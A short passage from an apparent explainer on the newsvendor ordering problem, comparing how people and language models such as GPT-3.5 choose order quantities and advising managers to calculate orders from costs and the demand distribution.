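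Researchers have also given the task to language models, with conflicting results. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* reports that six models all ordered below 225 of the high-profit product and above 75 of the low-profit one, as people do. But several barely distinguished between the products. GPT-3.5, for example, averaged 147 and 144, which looks more like ignoring the costs than adjusting for them too little. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) found that language models ordered close to the optimum and varied far less than people do. Neither result does much to explain why people miss the optimum.

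The experiments are evidence against choosing an order by intuition, but not against using the quantile. A manager who knows the costs and the distribution can calculate the order. If the manager has reasons to order a different amount, such as customers who never return after finding an empty shelf, the manager should include them in the cost of a shortage, where someone else can check them.
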